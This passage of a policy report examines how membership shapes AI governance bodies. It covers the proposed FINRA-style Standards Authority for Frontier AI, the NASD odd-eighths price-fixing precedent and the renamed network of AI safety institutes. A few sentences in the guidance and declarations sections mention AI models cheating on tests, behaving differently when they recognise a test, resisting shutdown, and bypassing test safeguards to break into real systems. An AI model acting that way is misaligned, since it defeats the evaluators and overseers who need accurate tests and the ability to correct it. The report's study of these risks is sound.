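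That may become harder to change. Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, because trusted relationships work faster. Established bodies usually have this advantage, and it favours their existing members. If governments take the advice, correcting the arrangement later would mean changing the habits of public agencies as well as those of six companies.

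### What each choice of members cost

Broad membership made the Partnership slower and its positions less clear. It took more than two years to begin taking positions on specific policies, while the Forum published its first brief within three months. The comparison is unfair to the Partnership, because describing what four similar companies already do is easier than settling a dispute between a seller of facial recognition and its critics. The Partnership also lost at least one member that wanted firmer positions.

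The Forum's narrow membership made agreement easier, though the sharing agreement still took twenty months. The larger drawback is that outsiders have less reason to accept its judgements. It can report an "emerging industry consensus" on biological risk, but not a broader one. A civil society group that joined later would find the thresholds and vocabulary already in use.

The Forum's authority is also less secure than its membership suggests. Nvidia's alliance includes far more companies, and three of the Forum's members are planning another body, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

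## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the brokers' regulator it copies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, are planning a separate body to write safety standards for the most capable AI models, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. In September 2026 the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, so they were still deciding who would belong and who would vote. The Partnership on AI was at about this stage when it rebuilt its board in four months.

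### From an essay to a working group

The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, dated 14 July 2026, he urged the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Developers would share their most capable models with it for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

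Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His essay promises board seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives but does not say how many. Axios, which interviewed him, describes a board with an independent majority, a much stronger commitment that does not appear in the essay.

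Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 16 July that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted more government involvement than this plan provides. He favoured a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a model's release.

For a while a federal role looked likely. On 17 July Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was reviewing a plan for such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC was the natural choice because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

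The plan then stalled. Most of what is publicly known about the next stage comes from The Information's 24 September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cited unnamed people. According to Stan's account of it, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese summary by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

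The companies have confirmed much less. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI also said the work built on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

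| Statement | Date in 2026 | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The US should create an industry-funded body under federal oversight | 14 July | Hassabis, publicly |
| The White House is reviewing a version under the SEC | 17 July | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body | 15 September | OpenAI, publicly |
| The body has a name, a launch date and a list of functions, and no government oversight | 24 September | Unnamed sources |

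### What the body would do

According to 李's summary, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and approve the firms and individuals who audit the laboratories. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

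Approving auditors may be the most powerful of these functions. An auditor loses its customers if its approval is withdrawn, so the body that grants approval can influence every audit without conducting any. If the three founders control the board, they will decide which auditors may inspect their companies.

Incident reports could widen the body's threat model, because accidents also happen in areas the founders did not have in mind. Hassabis's proposed tests concentrate on cyberattacks, biological threats and deception by AI systems. If companies had to report only hacking and weapons incidents, the board would mostly see evidence about dangers the founders already test for. Also requiring them to report, say, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm would give the board a different kind of evidence every month.

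People under discussion for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of them had not yet been approached. The candidates would bring experience of government and of testing models, but none of those named comes from a trade union, a consumer group or a foreign government.

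### Four choices that are still open

Under Hassabis's proposal, the body itself would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updating them regularly. A high threshold would spare smaller developers the expense of testing, but it would also keep them from voting if only frontier developers get industry seats. A low threshold would subject the founders' competitors to rules that the founders wrote. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a company whose models are strong at biology but weak at coding could count as a frontier developer under some benchmarks but not others.

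A company could be covered by the standards without being a member, or be a member without being covered. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were undecided. A developer that joined only after its models crossed the threshold would find the rules already written, as the newcomers to the Basel Committee did in 2009.

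Developers of open-weight models are not expected in the first round of members, but they have a particular reason to want an early vote, because they would be the first to notice a standard that favors closed models. Hassabis expects laboratories to help fix critical weaknesses found after a model's release. OpenAI can do that overnight on its own servers, but nobody can repair a copy that someone else has already downloaded. A standard that assumes later repair would therefore suit closed models. Requiring more testing before an open release might be reasonable on safety grounds and still give the founders a commercial advantage.

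The third choice is how to fund the body. If three founders paid equal shares, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggested that companers should sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the writing of standards. Two of the three had been senior AI officials at American government agencies. They also wanted seats reserved from the start for allied governments and public interest groups, arguing that the public would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

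The remaining choice is who can change the rules, and FINRA's members do not have the final say. Federal law requires FINRA to submit its rule changes to the SEC, which can also add or delete rules on its own initiative. In a body without a supervisor, the founding documents alone would determine who could change its rules. If they required unanimity among three founders, one company could keep a rival out indefinitely, whereas under a two-thirds rule any two could admit it.

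### The argument over starting without a supervisor

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI companies' version has no such oversight. Austin thinks it is unlikely to get any, because Congress is deadlocked and the administration is hostile to slowing AI down. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, accepted in July that a voluntary start was pragmatic but asked for a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. By September the plan no longer included the federal oversight Hassabis had proposed, and no public timetable had replaced it.

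Competitors worry less about weak rules than about rules written against them. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Like everyone in this dispute who builds models, Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained anonymously that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

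The founders' main argument is that time is short. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear ones, could be in open models beyond any government's control within 18 months. Congress was unlikely to pass anything before the end of 2026, and the unnamed sources said the White House had asked the companies to go first. Lehane cited airlines as competitors who help each other on safety, but the comparison is only partly useful because American airlines cooperate under a federal regulator that can ground their aircraft.

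The brokers' own history is a better precedent for the founders, because the industry body came first and the law followed. Investment firms formed a voluntary association, the Investment Bankers Conference, in 1936. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed such associations to register with the SEC and accept its supervision, and in 1939 the group became the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. But the SEC already existed in 1936 and wanted an association it could supervise, whereas in September 2026 the White House had just dropped the equivalent plan.

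### What the White House accord changed

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about the new authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and review by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the announcement included no means of enforcing them.

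The accord probably helps the planned authority. Six companies have now promised independent audits, including two whose chief executives had opposed the federal version, and someone will have to define a proper audit. The authority's reported functions already included approving auditors. But the accord also makes a supervisor less likely, because it lets the administration say that it has dealt with the matter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord only a start.

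Its effect on competition law is less clear. According to Austin, the text approves regular company meetings to set safety standards, which looks like a soft antitrust waiver. Yet the next morning the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, disclosed that it was investigating several of the signatories over possible harm to consumers. Austin suggests that the administration can choose which coordination to approve and which to threaten. Two weeks earlier, Lehane had said that the three companies needed no waiver to work together on safety. Two senators had nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take companies' data.

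Informal White House approval is a poor substitute for supervision. The SEC has to follow published procedures when it rejects a FINRA rule, and FINRA can challenge the rejection in court. A company that relied on the accord would have to guess what the White House might object to, and it would be safest to assume that included anything that slowed development.

### The missing odd eighths

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its predecessor, the NASD, did much the same but also owned the Nasdaq stock market, so it regulated the dealers whose business its own market depended on.

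That arrangement allowed Nasdaq dealers to avoid certain share prices, as the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. A dealer quotes one price at which it will buy a share and a higher one at which it will sell, and keeps the difference, called the spread. Christie and Schultz examined quotes from 1991 for 100 of Nasdaq's most active stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used prices ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Dealers used every eighth in a comparison group of 100 similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges.

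If every quote ends in an even eighth, the smallest possible spread is two eighths, or 25 cents, instead of 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them at the quoted prices would lose at least $250 to the spread, when the loss might otherwise have been as low as $125.

Christie and Schultz had no confession or document, but they argued that dozens of dealers competing for the same customers would not all avoid the same prices for so long without at least a tacit understanding. Other economists, including Merton Miller, replied that prices cluster on round fractions in competitive markets too. That is true, but it doesn't easily explain why dealers changed their quotes when newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen abruptly began to use odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, as Christie,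 Schultz and Jeffrey Harris showed in a second paper.

The Justice Department and the SEC both investigated, and unlike the economists, they had tapes of traders' telephone calls. In July 1996 the Justice Department sued 24 large dealers and settled with them the same day. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

The SEC's August 1996 report on the NASD described how dealers had telephoned competitors to complain when those competitors narrowed a spread. It found that the NASD had known of signs of the pricing convention before the study and had not looked into them properly. Meanwhile, the NASD had put a great deal of effort into pursuing small firms that cost the dealers money by trading rapidly through Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders. The SEC concluded that the dealers had too much influence over their own regulation.

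This is unusually good evidence of members shaping a body's threat model, because the NASD's priorities can be compared with what its market was doing at the time. The NASD scrutinized the people who annoyed its most powerful members but not those members themselves. The dealers dominated it from within even though it had thousands of member firms, so narrow membership was not the cause.

### Half the seats and $100 million

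The NASD had already started to reform itself. In late 1994 it asked a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its structure, and in 1995 the committee recommended separating regulation from the running of the market and giving the public more seats. The NASD set up a regulatory subsidiary early in 1996. Federal investigations were under way throughout, so it is unclear how far the NASD would have gone without them.

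The SEC's settlement in August 1996 turned good intentions into obligations. The NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, accepted a formal censure and agreed to:

- give at least half the seats on its board, and on the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries, to people from outside the industry
- give its regulatory staff more independence from members
- apply uniform standards when admitting new firms
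- spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, inspections and enforcement.

Without adjusting for inflation, that is $20 million a year, nearly seven times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. The correction took 26 months from the newspaper reports to the settlement, which came 57 years after the NASD's founding.

Adding outside seats did not settle the matter permanently. FINRA succeeded the NASD in 2007, and its public governors now outnumber those from industry. But Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests gradually move the board away from public priorities. Kahn reports complaints that FINRA is still lenient with big firms. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA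 gained the power to put a warning label on high-risk firms, it labelled none, although a consulting firm for securities lawyers counted at least 13 that deserved it.

### What the AI version would lack

The SEC had supervised the NASD since 1939, but the dealers still kept their spreads wide, so supervision clearly does not guarantee against capture. Supervision still mattered because the SEC could obtain evidence, publish a damning account of the NASD and then dictate terms that the NASD could not refuse.

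Some of that pressure would exist without an SEC. The Justice Department, investors and customers could still sue AI companies that used a safety body to fix prices or exclude a rival. But antitrust law protects competition, so three companies that set prices independently but agreed on lax tests for biological risk might not violate it. An auditor's leniency toward its clients would be an antitrust issue only if it hurt a competitor.

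Publicity also worked fast in 1994, before any agency had issued an order, which is the most encouraging part of the story for the AI companies. It depended on two professors, Christie and Schultz, being able to compare Nasdaq's quotes with those of another market. The equivalent for AI would be published test results, detailed enough for outsiders to compare different laboratories' models. Hassabis proposes that laboratories publish technical descriptions of their models, which would at first be encouraged but not required. If a standards body kept the test results to itself, even for sound security reasons, a study like Christie and Schultz's would be impossible.

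The brokers also could not leave the NASD. By 1996 federal law required nearly every brokerage that dealt with the public to belong, so members had to accept the new board and pay for the extra inspectors. A founder of the AI authority that disliked a reform could move its money and models elsewhere, perhaps back to the Forum. Being able to leave gives the founders a veto over later corrections even if the written rules give them none, and an independent majority on the board would not remove it.

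Rejected applicants would be in the weakest position. The SEC made the NASD adopt uniform admission standards because it found that the association applied its criteria unevenly. A developer turned away by the new AI authority could complain to the press or bring an expensive antitrust case, but it could not appeal to a regulator.

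## The international network of AI safety institutes

A government that wanted to join the international network of AI safety institutes would be little better off than a developer that the planned AI authority had turned away. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right. In December 2025 its ten members dropped the word "safety" from its name and shifted their focus to the science of measurement, which shows that a threat model can change even when the membership stays the same.

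### Ten members and no published criterion

Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed early in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, launched the network. The statement set no specific goals, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It said only that cooperation "may include" activities such as coordinated research and shared tests.

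Two of the eleven signatories, Germany and Italy, did not become members in their own right. They take part only through the EU, although France, also an EU country, has its own seat. In September 2024 Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, announced that the last place would go to Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul. Members did not need to have an institute already, and CSIS took the inclusion of Australia, France and Kenya as a sign that more institutes were to come. France did have a new programme for testing general-purpose models, which may have helped its case. The other members were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU, making ten in all.

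China and India had not signed in Seoul either. Adan and colleagues thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include China, despite its importance in AI development and its apparent willingness to join international efforts. India has since announced its own safety institute and hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, where the network's members planned to meet, but it is not a member. No country in Latin America or the Middle East is a member, and Kenya is the only member from Africa.

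CSIS wrote that the United States stood to gain from the network, which would help set safety practices that mostly affect American companies and would bring American officials together with the EU's AI Office, which was about to write rules for those companies. These benefits did not depend on who was president, which may be why the next administration stayed in the network.

When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, its members listed four priorities in their mission statement: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". They planned to pursue inclusion by sharing information and technical tools, and did not mention adding members. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's first three areas of work as the risks of synthetic content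 (such as fabricated images and audio), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The United States was the first chair.

The members also announced more than $11 million for research. Of this, $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the American foreign aid agency, to build up AI safety work in the countries it assisted. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

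### What the joint tests covered

In February 2025 the members published an exercise testing how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer the same request in Swahili. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant. The new American administration was three weeks old by then, but the exercise must have begun before it took office, so the American absence is weak evidence of a change in policy.

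Britain, Singapore and Japan also led the exercise described in the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (July 2025). The members tested AI agents, which are systems that plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses.

The joint work contributed to shared conclusions about method. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the British institute AISI published in February 2026, lists eight points on which members agreed. One was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. Members also agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as the models inside them, but had not agreed on how to do this.

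The network's choice of languages as a subject is the best sign that membership influenced its work, because an all-English-speaking group would have had less reason to start there. But Singapore and Japan were founding members with established institutes, so the example doesn't show what a latecomer or a poorer member could achieve.

### Why "safety" left the name

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* offers the justification that better testing builds public trust, which speeds up adoption and creates jobs. A year earlier, the members had promised above all to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and reduce the harm.

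Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the American institute under Biden, had already made the argument about adoption in 2024, when she told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". The members still argued that trust promotes adoption and that adoption drives innovation, but they dropped the claim that safety promotes trust.

Two national institutes had changed their names before the network did. In February 2025, less than four weeks after President Trump took office, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told it to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

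*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the American aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, though the institute only got that name seven months later.

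The founding membership cannot explain this shift, because the network had the same ten members before and after it. For the United States, the change of government is a good explanation. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 brief *The global AI safety institute network, explained* had named elections and funding as the two outside forces most likely to steer the institutes, and this forecast is better evidence than an explanation found after the event.

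Britain fits this pattern less well. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, so the government that renamed the institute had itself helped launch a "safety" network in San Francisco three months earlier. Labour had also campaigned for binding rules on companies that make advanced models, which would have moved Britain in the opposite direction. Something other than the British election changed ministers' minds. Trump's return is an obvious possible cause, but the timing alone does not prove it.

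Some of the shift may also be the name changing to match work the network was already doing. Testing was one of the founders' four priorities, and it was the easiest thing for ten technical offices to do together. The shift was also easier because the network had no charter to amend and its founding documents were vague. The Centre for Future Generations observed that each institute could decide for itself what the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the Seoul agreement meant. Thelen and Mahoney use the term "conversion" for turning such loosely worded commitments to a new purpose.

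Founding membership still mattered in one respect. The United States had assembled the group, chaired it first and hosted the December meeting, so a change in its position was bound to have a large effect on the others. A network of forty governments might have resisted longer, or at least argued in public, but it could not have stopped CAISI from changing its own work.

### Which risks the new guidance covers

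The network, now NAAIMES for short, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document advises independent evaluators on tests that software scores automatically, often with another AI model as the judge. It focuses on what a model can do and leaves several other kinds of test for separate or later work.

| Kind of test | Question it answers | In the 2026 guidance? |
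|---|---|---|
| Automated capability test | Can the model do this task? | Yes |
| Safeguard test | Can a determined user get round the model's protections? | No |
| Agent test | What can the model do with tools and a long task? | No, but next on the agenda |
| Expert assessment | Can it do specialised work to a professional standard? | No |
| Propensity test | How likely is it to behave in a certain way? | No |
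| Human uplift study | Does it help people do something they could not do with, say, an internet search? | No |

The omissions matter most for the gravest risks. A model could answer 80 percent of a set of exam questions about viruses, but that score would not show whether a novice with the model would get further in a laboratory than one with a search engine. Only an uplift study can measure that difference. A capability test also does not show whether a model would resist being switched off, since that depends on its propensities.

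The network's guidance focuses on automated tests for practical reasons. New evaluators will probably start with these tests because they are cheap and easy to repeat, and other guides already cover agents and uplift studies. The network does give the risk of cyber misuse as one reason to run a test. It also warns that models may cheat, or behave differently when they recognise a test. These behaviours are exactly what concerns people who worry about loss of human control, but the network treats them here as sources of measurement error.

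Some evaluators start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. A threat model does something similar for a whole institution. In February the members agreed that every test needs a clear objective, but they left open whether it also needs a risk model, partly because some tests only compare performance on public benchmarks. By July the guidance mentioned threat models as one of several things an evaluator might draw on.

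The network wrote advice that an evaluator could apply to almost any danger, or to none, instead of replacing one list of dangers with another. It left the choice to its members and their evaluators. The members still address severe risks in their own work. In one of the essays that accompanied the guidance, Canada's institute discussed how to publish test methods while withholding sensitive details such as data on chemical and biological hazards. According to AISI, the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, which would bring back some of the subjects of the 2025 exercise.

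### Three tiers of membership

The official announcement of the San Francisco meeting described the network's ten members as "initial", so the founders at least hinted at growth. Adan and colleagues proposed a way to manage that growth, modelled on bodies such as ISO that have more than one class of member.

| Tier | Who would qualify | Vote? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with a safety institute or an equivalent body | Yes | All shared resources, and leadership of working groups |
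| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | No | Working groups and some resources |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society | No | Particular projects |

The associate tier could also include governments that the core members are wary of working with closely. Adan and colleagues suggested that Chinese universities, technical organisations or prominent individuals might join as associates or observers even if the Chinese government did not. Companies would only be observers, because critics already thought the institutes were too close to the firms whose models they test.

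Tiered membership lets a network admit more countries without slowing decisions, but it can also make a temporary advantage permanent. Under the proposal, the countries with the most developed institutes, which in 2024 were Britain and the United States, would have permanent places on a small secretariat. One to three other core members would rotate through it. Had the network adopted this plan, the United States would have kept its place through the change of administration, regardless of what its institute did afterward. The strict test for the core tier might also have made Kenya an associate, leaving Africa without a vote.

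The members have informally adopted a small part of the idea. Companies and civil society organisations attended the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, though as guests without defined rights.

Formally adding members would take little effort at present. Raimondo and Blinken added Kenya within four months of the Seoul summit without having to amend a treaty or win a vote. New members would inherit one non-binding guide, far less than the rulebook that new members of the Basel Committee inherited. The network's two years without a new member therefore look more like the result of a choice, or a lack of applicants, than of lock-in. Enlargement could become harder if governments begin to write the network's methods into law.

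### Trust, secrecy and capacity

The first argument for keeping the network small is trust. Companies let institutes test unreleased models voluntarily, and they may stop if the results are shared with governments they do not know. Some results directly concern national security, such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack. Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities could also help a rival country build a stronger model.

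These are serious reasons to restrict certain information, but they do not justify limiting membership to these ten. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Four of the ten, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so a limit based on secrecy would probably divide the current members. The network could share other material, such as testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons from setting up an institute, with nearly any government at little risk.

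The shift to measurement further weakens the argument that the network must limit its membership to protect secrets. The July 2026 guidance is public and mostly about existing tests, so the network has much less reason to exclude outsiders than it would if it shared classified findings.

Capacity is a better argument, because a country with no specialists would contribute little, and the members already differ widely. The Centre for Future Generations reported £100 million in initial funding for the British institute, $10 million for the American one in 2024–25 and 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada's, and expected these gaps to affect who had influence. The best-funded institute later helped lead both joint exercises and became coordinator, which fits the explanation based on power.

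Not every country needs its own institute. Adan and colleagues liked the idea of regional institutes that would each represent many states, as the EU already represents Germany and Italy. They also wrote that admitting more countries would bring the ten current members money, staff, more consistent rules across borders, and people who might notice dangers they had overlooked. Leaving out countries with advanced AI, such as China and the United Arab Emirates, makes rules more likely to diverge.

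### Rules that African states did not write

A single African member cannot represent the whole continent. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, argue that AI governance institutions are forming now, mostly without African governments, and that the results will be hard to reverse. African states could come to depend on foreign rules as well as foreign technology. Iluobe and Selvan cite Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, state capacity and languages differ.

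The evidence comes from 35 speeches, press releases and public statements, and from the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. All thirteen countries strongly emphasised economic development. Only Nigeria and Morocco gave safety a high priority in their strategies, and six gave it a low one. When governments discussed risks, they concentrated on disinformation, data privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about the concentration of power or the dangers of increasingly capable models.

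African governments may be missing from the network because nobody invited them, or because most have more urgent uses for their officials and have not tried to join. Many developing countries viewed the first IPCC meetings in the same way. Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce resources explain part of the pattern, but argue that disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm, so safety should not be postponed as a luxury. They add that large technology firms help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

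Their documents show how governments talk about AI in public. They don't show who sought a seat, but they suggest what more African members would bring. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tension. Of the network's first three areas of work, synthetic content was the closest to this problem, but it had disappeared from the members' stated aims by December 2025. Kenya was a member throughout, so one seat was evidently not enough to keep the subject there.

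### Four other places to go

Governments that find the network too small or too cautious now have several alternatives. The most formal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and Ethiopia joined a year later. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists 29 founders, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. The network has one African member, though the two bodies have different functions.

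China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the new organisation sits outside the United Nations system and that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. The network had hoped to offer similar help with USAID's money. The organisation's founding agreement commits it to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua also quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, telling the founders, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." However, China proposed the organisation and provides its headquarters in Shanghai, so the founders' influence is as much a question there as it is in the network.

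The second grouping formed in September 2026 around a short statement by leaders who wanted mandatory tests before companies release their most capable models. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain thresholds. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the first signatories, who came from twenty countries and the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries, including Norway, Germany, Spain, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Kazakhstan signed both this call and the Shanghai agreement, so governments can join both groupings. The United States and China were both missing from the call, according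 to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

In Paris on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a third text. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models, particularly for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and for loss of control. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also recognises that NAAIMES could make test methods "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". But the companies promised to support outside testing only "where appropriate".

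Many of the network's own members signed one of these texts. The September column below uses the names published on the 21st.

| Network member | Seoul, May 2024 | Call for control, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
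| Kenya | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Yes | No | No |

Within a year of removing "safety" from the network's name, eight of the ten members had signed a text about controlling frontier models. This fits the view that the change in Washington mattered more than a general loss of interest in the dangers. The evidence is not conclusive, because signing a declaration is easy and governments may have grown more worried in 2026. The September signatories mentioned recent cases of AI systems bypassing test safeguards and breaking into real systems. Either way, members that wanted to discuss loss of control did so elsewhere and left the network to work on measurement, an example of layering across a whole field.

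Guterres made the widest proposal, at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked UN member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that he also wanted action against weapons that make their own decisions. The summit's other demands concerned capacity more than control, including investment in the Global South and regional pools of AI processors. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

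Every UN member could help write such a framework, so none would start as a latecomer. But it would also need the participation of the governments that host the leading developers, and the United States had voted in February against even appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

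## What made correction slow or costly across the cases

Few institutions include everyone at the start, so most later face demands to widen their membership. The table shows the number of years from each body's founding to its first major change in who could belong, vote or take part. It includes the Partnership on AI and the brokers' association NASD for comparison.

| Body | Founders | First major change | Years | Known money cost | Founding-era rules that survive | Authority lost to rivals |
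|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 12 countries, 1974 | 14 new members, 2009 | 34 | Unknown | Zero weight for a government's debt in its own currency | Little |
| ICANN | US government, engineers and firms, 1998 | User elections, 2000; end of US contract, 2016 | 2; 18 | $32 million for ending the contract | 1999 arbitration rules; no voting director for governments | Little |
| IPCC | Two UN agencies, open to all governments, 1988 | Committee on developing countries, 1989 | Under 1 | Unknown | Governments approve summaries by consensus | Little |
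| ISO | 25 countries, 1946 | Committee on developing countries, 1961 | 15 | Total unknown | One vote and one delegation per country | Unknown |
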